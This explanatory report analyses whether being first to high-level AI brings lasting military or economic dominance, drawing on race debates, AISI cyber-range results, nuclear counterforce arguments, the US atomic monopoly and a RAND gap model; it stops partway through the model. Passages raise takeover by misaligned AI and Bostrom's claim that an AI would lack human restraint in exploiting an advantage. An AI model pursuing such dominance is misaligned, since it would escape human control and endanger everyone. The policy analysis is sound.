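# Being first to high-level AI: dominance, catch-up, and the choice between alignment, speed and cooperation

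## The position of being first to high-level AI

High-level AI is artificial intelligence that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a few researchers maintain it already exists. Much of the argument about AI policy depends on how much power the first company, state or coalition to reach high-level AI would gain over the others, how long that power would last, and what the leader should do in the meantime.

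Suppose that in March a developer finishes a system that can do the work of its engineers, as well as that of chemists, lawyers and military planners. The developer's nearest rival will need until November to build something equal. The developer is the leader, the rival is the follower, and the lead is eight months. During that time the leader can run many copies of the system at once and use them to design the next system, sell services, invent weapons or break into computer networks. But the leader can't be sure that the system will do what its developers want. The lead will end in November, or earlier if the follower steals the system, so the leader has to decide how to use the time.

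### The terms

Most writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for roughly what this report calls high-level AI, but their definitions differ. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces a research programme at the American policy institute RAND, use the term to mean human-level or better cognition over a wide variety of tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a stricter standard, requiring a system that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and pursues complex goals on its own over long periods. A developer could be first by the looser definition and still be well short of the stricter one. Superintelligence would be more capable still, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

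A system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and robustly aligned when it keeps doing so in new situations and under pressure. Those intentions may be good or bad. A leader with a perfectly aligned system could use it to subjugate everyone else, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the misuse of aligned AI as a separate catastrophe from a takeover by misaligned AI.

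An eight-month lead can mean a small or a large difference in capability, depending on how fast AI is progressing. If progress is slow, most customers may be unable to tell the two products apart. If AI systems are by then speeding up the development of their own successors (recursive self-improvement), the gap may be enormous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essays did much to popularise the idea of a race, as arguing that mere months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

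Being first usually brings some benefit, such as early revenue or the pick of the best engineers. Any such benefit is a first-mover advantage, even if it soon fades. A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder to "achieve complete world domination".

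A decisive strategic advantage is very hard to achieve, and the power it requires changes over time. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get its way in any of those wars. The wars are weaker evidence than they look, because the United States limited its own violence. They show how much superiority a country needs to impose its will by means it is willing to use.

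Writers disagree about whether an actor must be willing to use a decisive strategic advantage in order to have one. Bostrom treats having the advantage and being willing to use it as separate questions. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on possible routes to world domination, rejects this separation because a weapon its owner would never use can hardly be decisive. A pathogen that killed 99% of humanity might be useful to a terrorist group but would be useless to a democracy. The essay therefore requires both the ability to stop every other actor from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own, and a plausible political will to do so.

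The American atomic monopoly after 1945 shows how much the choice of definition matters. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had a usable arsenal. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll. The United States arguably held a decisive advantage for a short time under Bostrom's definition, but not under the essay's. Even the first claim is open to doubt, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and a handful of bombs might not have broken it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom also argues that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such an advantage, like their reluctance to risk everything on an even bet, would not stop an artificial system. American restraint in 1947 is therefore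 weak evidence that a misaligned AI would show the same restraint.

Such an advantage could lead to what Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), calls a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. The idea appeals to Bostrom because a singleton could end arms races and other failures of coordination, but he worries that if it goes bad, no other society will remain to overtake it, intervene, or take in its emigrants.

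A decisive strategic advantage gives its holder the capacity to form a singleton, but the holder must still choose to do so by using superior technology to keep everyone else from catching up. Force is not the only means. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of an enforceable treaty that sets up one international AI laboratory and punishes defectors, which would give the participating governments a joint decisive advantage.

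### Someone is first, being first brings superiority, the superiority lasts

People who say that whoever gets to high-level AI first will rule the world are making three claims at once: that progress compounds once AI systems take over AI research, that the gap between the front-runner and the rest can then only widen, and that the front-runner will at some point turn its systems into weapons that disarm its rivals easily. In the "dominance doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe, each claim leads almost automatically to the next. But each needs its own evidence, and each can fail while the others hold.

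Rendall and colleagues say only that at most one party can win the race to high-level AI, which allows for no winner at all. Research might stall at a plateau, or several projects might arrive within days of each other, leaving the leader with very little advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* considers a near-tie likelier if the climb from human-level to strongly superhuman AI takes months or years than if it takes hours or weeks, and it expects the slower climb from systems built on today's language models.

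In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner states that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this assumes some level of capability at which an AI beats everything below it, including the level just below, and that there may be no such level. A system at level 30 might give its owner mastery over a rival at level 15 but none over a rival at level 29. On this view, being first matters only insofar as it puts the leader far enough ahead. The reply seems right, because matching human workers doesn't in itself make a rival one step behind helpless. But it is weaker if each step greatly speeds up the next, since a lead of one step then soon grows to fifteen. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much AI speeds up further AI research, which is an empirical question.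 Economists at RAND have a parallel concept, a decisive economic advantage, for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can't restore the balance.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the claim that superiority lasts the Durable Lead Assumption. Its proponents point to the cost of data centres, which latecomers struggle to match, and to export controls on advanced chips. The paper counters that advantages in AI erode fast, above all because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing power. In passages collected by Amadori and colleagues, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a more guarded position than they do, saying that democracies may be able to turn a temporary lead into a durable one. On this view, a leader has to make its lead durable while it is still ahead.

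The atomic monopoly brought superiority that did not last. Conversely, a leader might stay ahead in software for years but gain little power from it, because factories and armies change slowly. Even if all three claims are true, it doesn't follow that a country should race. According to Mateusz, an American advocate of racing must also show that the United States can build a decisive AI soon enough to justify the investment, that its supremacy would be good, and that racing is still the best bet once rivals have reacted to it.

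### A company ahead and a state ahead

"Leader" can mean a company ahead of other companies or a state ahead of other states, and the two leads can differ a good deal. In the earlier example, where the developer finishes in March, suppose a second company in the same country finishes in May. The developer then leads its nearest competitor by two months, while its country still leads the foreign rival by eight. If the developer holds its system back for three months of testing, it loses first place at home, but its country still has a system six months before anyone abroad. A government can therefore keep its lead through delays that would put one of its companies behind, which is one argument for governments to impose such delays on all their companies together.

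Companies are closest to building high-level AI. Mitre and Predd ask how the United States government should respond as leading AI companies near AGI. That government can regulate a company, forbid a release or take the project over, and Aschenbrenner expects it to nationalise AGI development to some extent once it grasps the stakes. Within the law, a company can turn its lead into power only commercially, by selling access to its system, refusing access, or keeping the system for its own research. It can't sign a treaty, and its own government might overrule any assurance it gave a foreign government.

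A state commands force, so it can openly use some advantages that a laboratory would have to hide. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a state can reveal a weapon and get what it wants just by threatening to use it, as nuclear powers do. A laboratory with a secret swarm of drones could benefit from it only while its own government didn't know about it. The laboratory could never make threats and would have to attack, and the essay expects hidden capabilities to do more harm for that reason. But a state's rivals may have nuclear weapons, while a company's rivals can mostly just sue it or hire away its staff. A national lead also doesn't belong to the nation as a whole. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

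### What to do with the months

The leader has three broad options, which it can combine. It can use part of its lead to work on alignment, holding the system back while researchers test and correct it. Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, calls this "cashing in" the lead. It can deploy fast, using the system for consequential work in business, weapons or AI research before anyone has adequately tested its alignment. Or it can cooperate with its rivals, offering them some of its advantage, such as access to the system or knowledge of how to make it safe, in exchange for restraint.

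How attractive each of these looks depends heavily on how long the leader expects to stay ahead. Suppose adequate testing takes three months. A leader that expects an eight-month lead can finish testing and still be five months ahead. A leader that expects a two-month lead would fall behind before the tests were finished, so it will be tempted to skip them. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* illustrates this pressure with the atomic bomb. If America knew the Soviet Union would have the bomb the next year, it could either use its own at once or give up its advantage, and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to use it.

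Yet a short expected lead is also a reason to negotiate, because the leader will never again have as much to offer as it has today. A leader that expects to stay ahead permanently has time for testing and a strong bargaining position, but little need to concede anything. Aschenbrenner proposes negotiating from such a position, by offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. Amodei's plan could start with less. In the essay that Mateusz quotes, he imagines a coalition of democracies with a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", that uses its military superiority as a threat and a share of the benefits of AI as an incentive. Mateusz doubts that a temporary advantage would give the coalition enough time to stabilise its position.

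The length of the lead also depends on what the leader does with it. Testing the system gives the follower time to catch up. Using the system for AI research may extend the lead, but it risks building the next generation on an untested system. Talking openly about dominance gives a rival more reason to steal or sabotage the system.

### A lead that is hard to see

The leader may not know how far ahead it is, or that it is ahead at all. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and developers' capability tests are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Racing encourages secrecy, so outsiders may not have seen a rival's best system. Mitre and Predd call the threshold of AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", so a developer could cross it without noticing or claim too soon to have crossed it. If a foreign intelligence service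 has secretly copied the system, the leader will keep planning as if it were still ahead.

A leader that underrates its lead will rush unnecessarily and skip safety work it had time to do, while one that overrates its lead may take months it doesn't have and let a less careful rival overtake it. The follower also has to guess the size of the gap, with even less information. Rendall and colleagues fear that two states with different estimates of the balance could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

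## How a lead in AI could become military dominance

To turn a lead in AI into military superiority, the leader must use its AI to break into networks, design weapons, run machines in the field, plan operations or disarm an enemy's nuclear forces. Breaking into networks takes little besides software and computers. The other uses also need factories, sensors, satellites or retrained armies, which may take longer to put in place than the lead lasts.

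### The claim that months could be enough

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case that a lead in AI could bring military dominance. He expects superintelligence, in the form of billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

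Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence of what a technological lead does on a battlefield. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops were dug in. The American-led coalition barely matched them in numbers but won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and stresses that the differences were ordinary: guided munitions, better sensors, better tank sights and early stealth aircraft. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

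If military technology advanced by a century in a decade, a lead of two or three years would produce the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years. The eight-month lead in the earlier example would be too short, because it would be worth less than seven years of progress. To open a gap of 20 to 30 years in eight months, military research would have to run at 30 to 45 times its normal speed. To do so in two months, it would have to run at 120 to 180 times its normal speed.

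Aschenbrenner's claim that "mere months" could be decisive therefore rests on rapid recursive self-improvement rather than on the Gulf War. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the think tank IAPS, relies on the same mechanism. Aschenbrenner suggests the first superhuman systems might be decisive even before anyone deploys them widely. They could shut down older militaries by hacking, guide a limited number of drones to threaten every opposing leader, or design new biological weapons.

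RAND's version of the worry is more tentative. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, lists "wonder weapons" first among the five problems. A wonder weapon is a decisive weapon that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a large advantage. Mitre's example was a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on computer networks so thorough that the victim can't retaliate in kind. But he also said that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. A wonder weapon would have to be an exception, so easy to use that its inventor needs no time to adopt it.

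Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that such exceptions are common. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for the university's Perry World House, he accepts that high-level AI would bring real military benefits. But he expects the advantage of being first to be smaller than most people think, because war is so competitive that opponents quickly learn to be unpredictable and to attack whatever is hurting them most. He also thinks that better and faster decisions, the most obvious benefits of AI, run into obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers rare. How far he is right depends on how a lead in AI would be turned into military dominance.

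### Cyber operations

A cyber campaign needs an AI that can find unknown flaws in software, chain them into a path through a network, and act before the defenders respond. It needs hardly any new hardware, so it could be the fastest route from a lead in AI to military dominance. The evidence is also best for this route, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on simulated company networks (cyber ranges).

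The oldest of these, The Last Ones, is a small and weakly defended network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. In both, the model starts with a foothold inside the network. Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security controls and its designers deliberately left no way in. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

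| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None |
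| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Every completed run |

According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test that had taken five months to design, build and secure. It had no human help. AISI admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend too.

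Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt whether an AI can dominate the level just below its own, and the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra bears on this. The two models come from the same company and are close together in its numbering, but on the same test of attacking networks, Sol scored zero and Astra got a perfect score. A modest step in capability can therefore make the difference between complete failure and complete success in such attacks. This doesn't show that Astra would beat Sol in a contest, because Sol wasn't defending the network.

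Zero Energy had no human security team, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

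These tests provide much less evidence about attacks on armed forces. Zero Energy simulates a commercial research firm, whereas a military attacker would face secret systems, unusual hardware and networks not connected to the internet. Taking over one network is also easier than carrying out a splendid first cyber strike, which would have to disable thousands of systems at a time the leader chose and leave none able to retaliate. The attacker would first need to map those systems, break into each one and stay hidden in all of them until the strike. No public test measures how long that would take or how often it would fail.

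Weisiger finds some reason for doubt in the fact that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use its full cyber capabilities. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from human hackers and the AISI results suggest that human performance is no longer the limit. Weisiger also sees no reliable way for an AI to cross an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. This is a better argument because it doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is, though careless or corrupt staff can still carry an infection across the gap.

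A cyber lead also decays. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls the advantage of moving first "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A defender with an equivalent system can find and repair the same flaws, and such a system may come soon. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first score on The Last Ones, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics have pointed to similar parity on other cyber benchmarks.

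In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary. A state whose communications go down will restore them unless someone attacks it by other means first. But he allows that a leading state could fight much more effectively for a short time if it could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its enemy's. It could use this opening only if its other forces already existed and were ready to move.

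### Faster weapons research

Here the AI supplies designs for new materials, guidance systems, explosives, sensors, or anything else a large staff of engineers might think of. Somebody must still run the experiments, build and test prototypes, set up production, and train people or machines to use the result. Fearon expects these steps to delay the military use of almost any AI-generated idea, and he points out that each step involves thousands of small decisions on which people and organisations disagree.

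The American F-117 stealth aircraft, one of the weapons behind the Gulf War result, shows how long the delay can be. The first demonstrator flew in 1977, and the first squadron became operational nearly six years later, in 1983, even though the secret programme had high priority. AI could shorten this delay a good deal through better simulation and automated factories. But even a fifth of it would be longer than an eight-month lead, and the weapon would have to be designed first. Aschenbrenner also expects delay, acknowledging "many frictions" and saying that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years".

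In 1991 the coalition already had its better weapons and crews who had trained on them. It fought in open desert against a country with no nuclear weapons, and it bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before attacking on the ground. Weisiger draws a narrower lesson from the 2003 war, that an army unprepared for modern battle shouldn't fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. He expects a leader's gains against an advanced military to be real but smaller. The 1991 victory was lopsided, yet Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

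A lead in research can also lose its value before the leader fields the weapon. A follower that steals the design can skip the research, and one that learns only what the weapon does can start developing a defence. A weapon that has never been used in battle may not work. The leader's best protection against these risks is to produce the weapon quickly, which depends more on its industry than on its laboratories.

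### Autonomous forces in large numbers

The supply of trained people limits the size of most armed forces. An AI that can fly a drone, steer a boat or aim a gun removes that limit, because a copy of the program costs almost nothing and needs no training. It could also coordinate thousands of machines faster than any human staff.

The machines still need motors, batteries, explosives and radio links. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories turning out "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones", on the assumption that automation sets off an industrial explosion. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones in its war, made roughly two million of them in 2024 by its government's count, and one billion would be five hundred times as many. A leader whose industry hasn't yet grown could field enough drones to affect one battle or region, but not enough to overrun a major power.

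Opponents would also adapt. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and plain netting, and Weisiger considers this normal. Any system that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target, and modern firepower is so heavy that nothing survives long at the front. How fast the leader can replace its machines therefore limits what they can achieve. But Weisiger concedes that drone swarms acting at superhuman speed might overwhelm local defences and so remove the features of modern war that cause such heavy losses in attacks on prepared positions.

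Fearon expects the opposite, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory, so better surveillance and targeting should hurt the attacker more than the defender. The evidence from early drone use is mixed, since drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh but also helped Ukraine hold off Russia. If Fearon is right, cheap autonomous weapons would make the leader very hard to invade without making it much better at invading others. He presents this as a guess, and it would be wrong if swarms could destroy a defender's weapons from a distance before the attacker had to advance.

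A small force that attacks by surprise doesn't need this mass. Fearon mentions the Ukrainian operation that smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked its airfields. An AI that could find and track individual leaders would make such raids far more dangerous, and a raid of this kind is probably the most plausible form of Aschenbrenner's limited swarm. But a country that is behind in AI can smuggle drones too. The target country's surviving officers might also retaliate with everything they had left, which in several countries includes nuclear weapons.

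### Better planning and intelligence

An AI that plans campaigns and analyzes intelligence needs less equipment than a drone army. It needs sensors, secure links and commanders willing to act on its advice. An armed force that already runs its operations on digital systems could start using such an AI within weeks, though learning when to trust it would take longer.

Superior intelligence helps least where the opponent can choose at random. Suppose a defender has one reserve and two roads to guard, and the attacker will take one of them. If the defender tosses a coin to decide where to post the reserve, the attacker will find its road open half the time, however good its planning. To do better, the attacker needs sensors that show where the reserve went after the toss, or vehicles fast enough to move before the reserve can shift. Fearon also uses the example of a general tossing coins in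 private, and argues more broadly that no AI can predict the outcome of a process that depends on a vast number of unobservable details, such as whether a limited war would turn nuclear.

Weisiger argues that an AI might find the best available military plan, but that the plan could still be a gamble. In 1940 the German army defeated France by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but its forces could have been encircled if the French and British had recognized the deception in time and sent troops to the Ardennes. Weisiger also expects the first military AI systems to have blind spots that an enemy would look for, since today's AI is impressive at solving problems but makes basic reasoning errors.

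Better planning still helps, because armies rarely behave as randomly as they should and large forces are hard to hide once they start to move. Over a long war, a side that wastes fewer shells and notices more opportunities will gain a great deal. But this advantage builds up slowly, so it suits a leader that expects to stay ahead for years.

### Defeating a rival's nuclear retaliation

A leader could succeed by every route described so far and still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The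 side that cares more may win even if it is weaker in every other way.

To escape the auction, the leader must be able to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they launch, stop them in flight, or do enough of both that the damage from the remaining weapons is tolerable. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible. He suggests sensors that can find the quietest submarines, missile defences with thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, and millions of mouse-sized drones that sneak up to the enemy's launchers and sabotage them.

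*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives a more concrete account. It argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. Under certain conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, within the usual operating range, if the sky is clear. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because the satellites see it only for a moment. The same radar satellites could locate mobile missile launchers on land. Tens of thousands of interceptors, placed in orbit beforehand, would shoot down missiles launched by any surviving forces.

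Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of all this by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. His central measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping a weapon with the cost of the weapon itself. Against a $1 million missile, a $10 million interceptor leaves the defender at a disadvantage, while a $100,000 interceptor gives the defender the advantage.

But that example needs a hundredfold fall in price, because a tenfold fall would bring the interceptor only to $1 million, which is parity. Pimpale's own cost data make even a tenfold fall look hard to achieve. At the two launch companies he examines, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI made both free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove some 70% to 80% of production costs,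 which include welding, assembly, materials and bought-in parts. Pimpale replies that many parts are expensive for the same reason. A satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 although its components cost a few thousand, because the price covers testing and development for a small market. That is a fair point, but his case still depends on savings well beyond those from automating engineers' work.

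The argument also depends on the rival's costs not falling. A follower eight months behind would get the same savings eight months later, long before anyone had finished a global network of satellites. It therefore holds only if the gap is several years or keeps widening.

Fearon thinks money is a smaller problem than carrying out a disarming strike, which has to succeed against every weapon at nearly the same moment and can't be rehearsed. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and a hundred mobile launchers, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 110 is about one in three. At 99.9% each, it rises to roughly 90%. Missile defence could intercept some of the missiles fired by any that survive. Fearon's deeper objection is that the leader couldn't know whether its true figure was 99.9% or 95%, since no real test is possible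 and a single shared fault could ruin the whole operation.

The rival can also make the task harder. It can multiply decoys, harden and air-gap its command systems, load targeting data into missiles before launch so that they need no further contact, or move its missile submarines to large inland lakes. It can also give up missiles and hide bombs in the leader's ports or on the seabed. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it fears American missile defence. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable on any machine.

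Pimpale answers that most such measures would fail because the rival would pay more for each new silo than the leader would pay to counter it. That calculation doesn't apply well to bombs already hidden in a harbour. Both men think a nuclear power that did nothing would become more vulnerable, and both expect threatened states to react, perhaps dangerously, but they disagree about whether the reaction would come in time. Satellites and interceptors are visible in orbit, so the rival would probably have years of warning, but cyberattacks on its early-warning systems and drones near its bases might give it none. The evidence favours Fearon for leads of months, but there is much less evidence for either side if the lead is a decade and industry is automated.

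The leader would have to overcome more than one nuclear arsenal. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale ties decisive strategic advantage to the ability to disable all other states' arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage. If the United States led in AI and could disarm North Korea but not Russia, it would gain a valuable advantage in one region but still face competition everywhere else.

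### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This monopoly is the closest precedent for a lead in high-level AI, and the United States gained much less from it than seemed likely given its superiority.

The United States had very few atomic bombs at first. According to figures the government later declassified, the stockpile was 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Early bombs came in pieces, and a crew of about forty needed more than two days to assemble one. As late as 1948, the air force had only about thirty bombers able to carry them. When General Curtis LeMay ordered his crews to stage a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

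American planners also did not believe that the bombs would win a war. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East.

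Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the atomic bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any atomic weapons capacity held by a country that wasn't a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Both were reasoning as a leader does when it expects its lead to be short. Opponents thought an unprovoked attack immoral and doubted that Americans would support one. They also asked what would follow, since the United States had sent most of its army home and couldn't have occupied the Soviet Union. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the policy paper NSC 68 rejected preventive war on both moral and practical grounds, and President Truman publicly disowned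 the idea.

Soviet leaders behaved as though the threat was empty, or at least remote. During the monopoly they tightened their hold on Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, turned down the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for eleven months. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal kept the city going. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but this is impossible to prove because nobody knows whether Stalin ever intended one.

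The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, four years away. The Soviet Union tested one within weeks, in August 1949, helped by spies inside the American project.

This history supports Weisiger, who doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let its owner win everyday international disputes. But a lead in AI could be more useful than the lead in atomic bombs was. Atomic bombs could do little except destroy cities, so any threat to use one was a threat of mass killing, which a democracy found hard to make believable. A leader in AI could steal plans, disable a radar network or cripple a factory without killing anyone, and might deny having done it. AI systems may also extend the lead by helping to design better systems, which bombs could not do. Copies of a program are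 also easier to produce than plutonium was.

In other ways, an AI lead would be a weaker advantage than the American atomic monopoly. In 1948 no country could answer an American atomic attack in kind, but the country most likely to be second in AI already has nuclear weapons. The American monopoly lasted four years, while an AI lead may last months. Hiroshima had also proved that the bomb worked. A leader planning a disarming cyberattack would have no such proof, and it couldn't get any without revealing the weapon and giving its rivals a reason to close the gap.

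## How a lead in AI could become economic dominance

A leader that can't disarm its rivals might still outgrow them. With an economy ten or a hundred times the size of theirs, it could outspend them on research, infrastructure and weapons without attacking anyone. Followers usually prevent this by copying the leader's technology. In the twentieth century Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technologies that others had already paid to discover. High-level AI would break this pattern if it let the leader advance faster than followers could copy.

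*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND research report (Sytsma, 2026), tries to work out when a lead in AI would become economic dominance. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing lead that the follower eventually can't reverse, so it depends on whether the gap is growing. A leader five times as rich as its rival has no such advantage if its lead is shrinking. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term leaves open whether the leader could use its wealth to control anyone else.

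### Three gaps and their equations

Sytsma models two blocs that each use capital, people and AI to produce a single kind of output, and he tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap (x) is how much better the leader's AI and production methods are. The deployment gap (z) is how much more work AI does in the leader's economy. The hardware gap (h) is the leader's advantage in chips, data centres and electricity for running AI.

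Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the other bloc, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader that was twice as rich as the other bloc becomes four times as rich as it.

| Gap | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Technology (x) | φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h) |
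| Deployment (z) | ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if z is larger than h) |
| Hardware (h) | ψ + μ·y + λh·h |

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, an advantage from outside the model that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each λ measures how a gap affects its own growth, and is normally negative because followers catch up by imitating, buying and investing. If λ is −0.14 a year, a gap halves in about five years when nothing else affects it.

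The other terms link the gaps. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much better technology encourages wider use. μ is how much of an income advantage (y) goes into hardware. τ is a braking term that applies when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

The income gap is 0.3 times the gap in ordinary capital, such as factories and machinery, plus 0.7 times the sum of x and z. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, capital catches up and the income gap is x + z. Slow investment makes the income gap open more slowly, but as long as hardware is plentiful, it can't make a widening gap narrow.

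### How a gap feeds itself

A lead can grow because AI improves AI. In the model, this means λx is positive, so a larger technology gap widens faster. Sytsma calls any positive value an intelligence explosion. A positive λx always makes the blocs diverge, because nothing else in the equations can permanently cancel its effect.

Deployment can have the same effect even if technology leaks steadily to the follower. The leader's hospitals, factories and offices use its AI, their use shows developers what to improve, and the improved AI spreads to more hospitals, factories and offices. If hardware is plentiful, the gap widens without any intelligence explosion when

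β × ρ > λx × λz

The effect of deployment on learning, multiplied by the effect of better technology on deployment, must exceed the product of the two decay rates. Both decay rates are negative here, so their product is positive.

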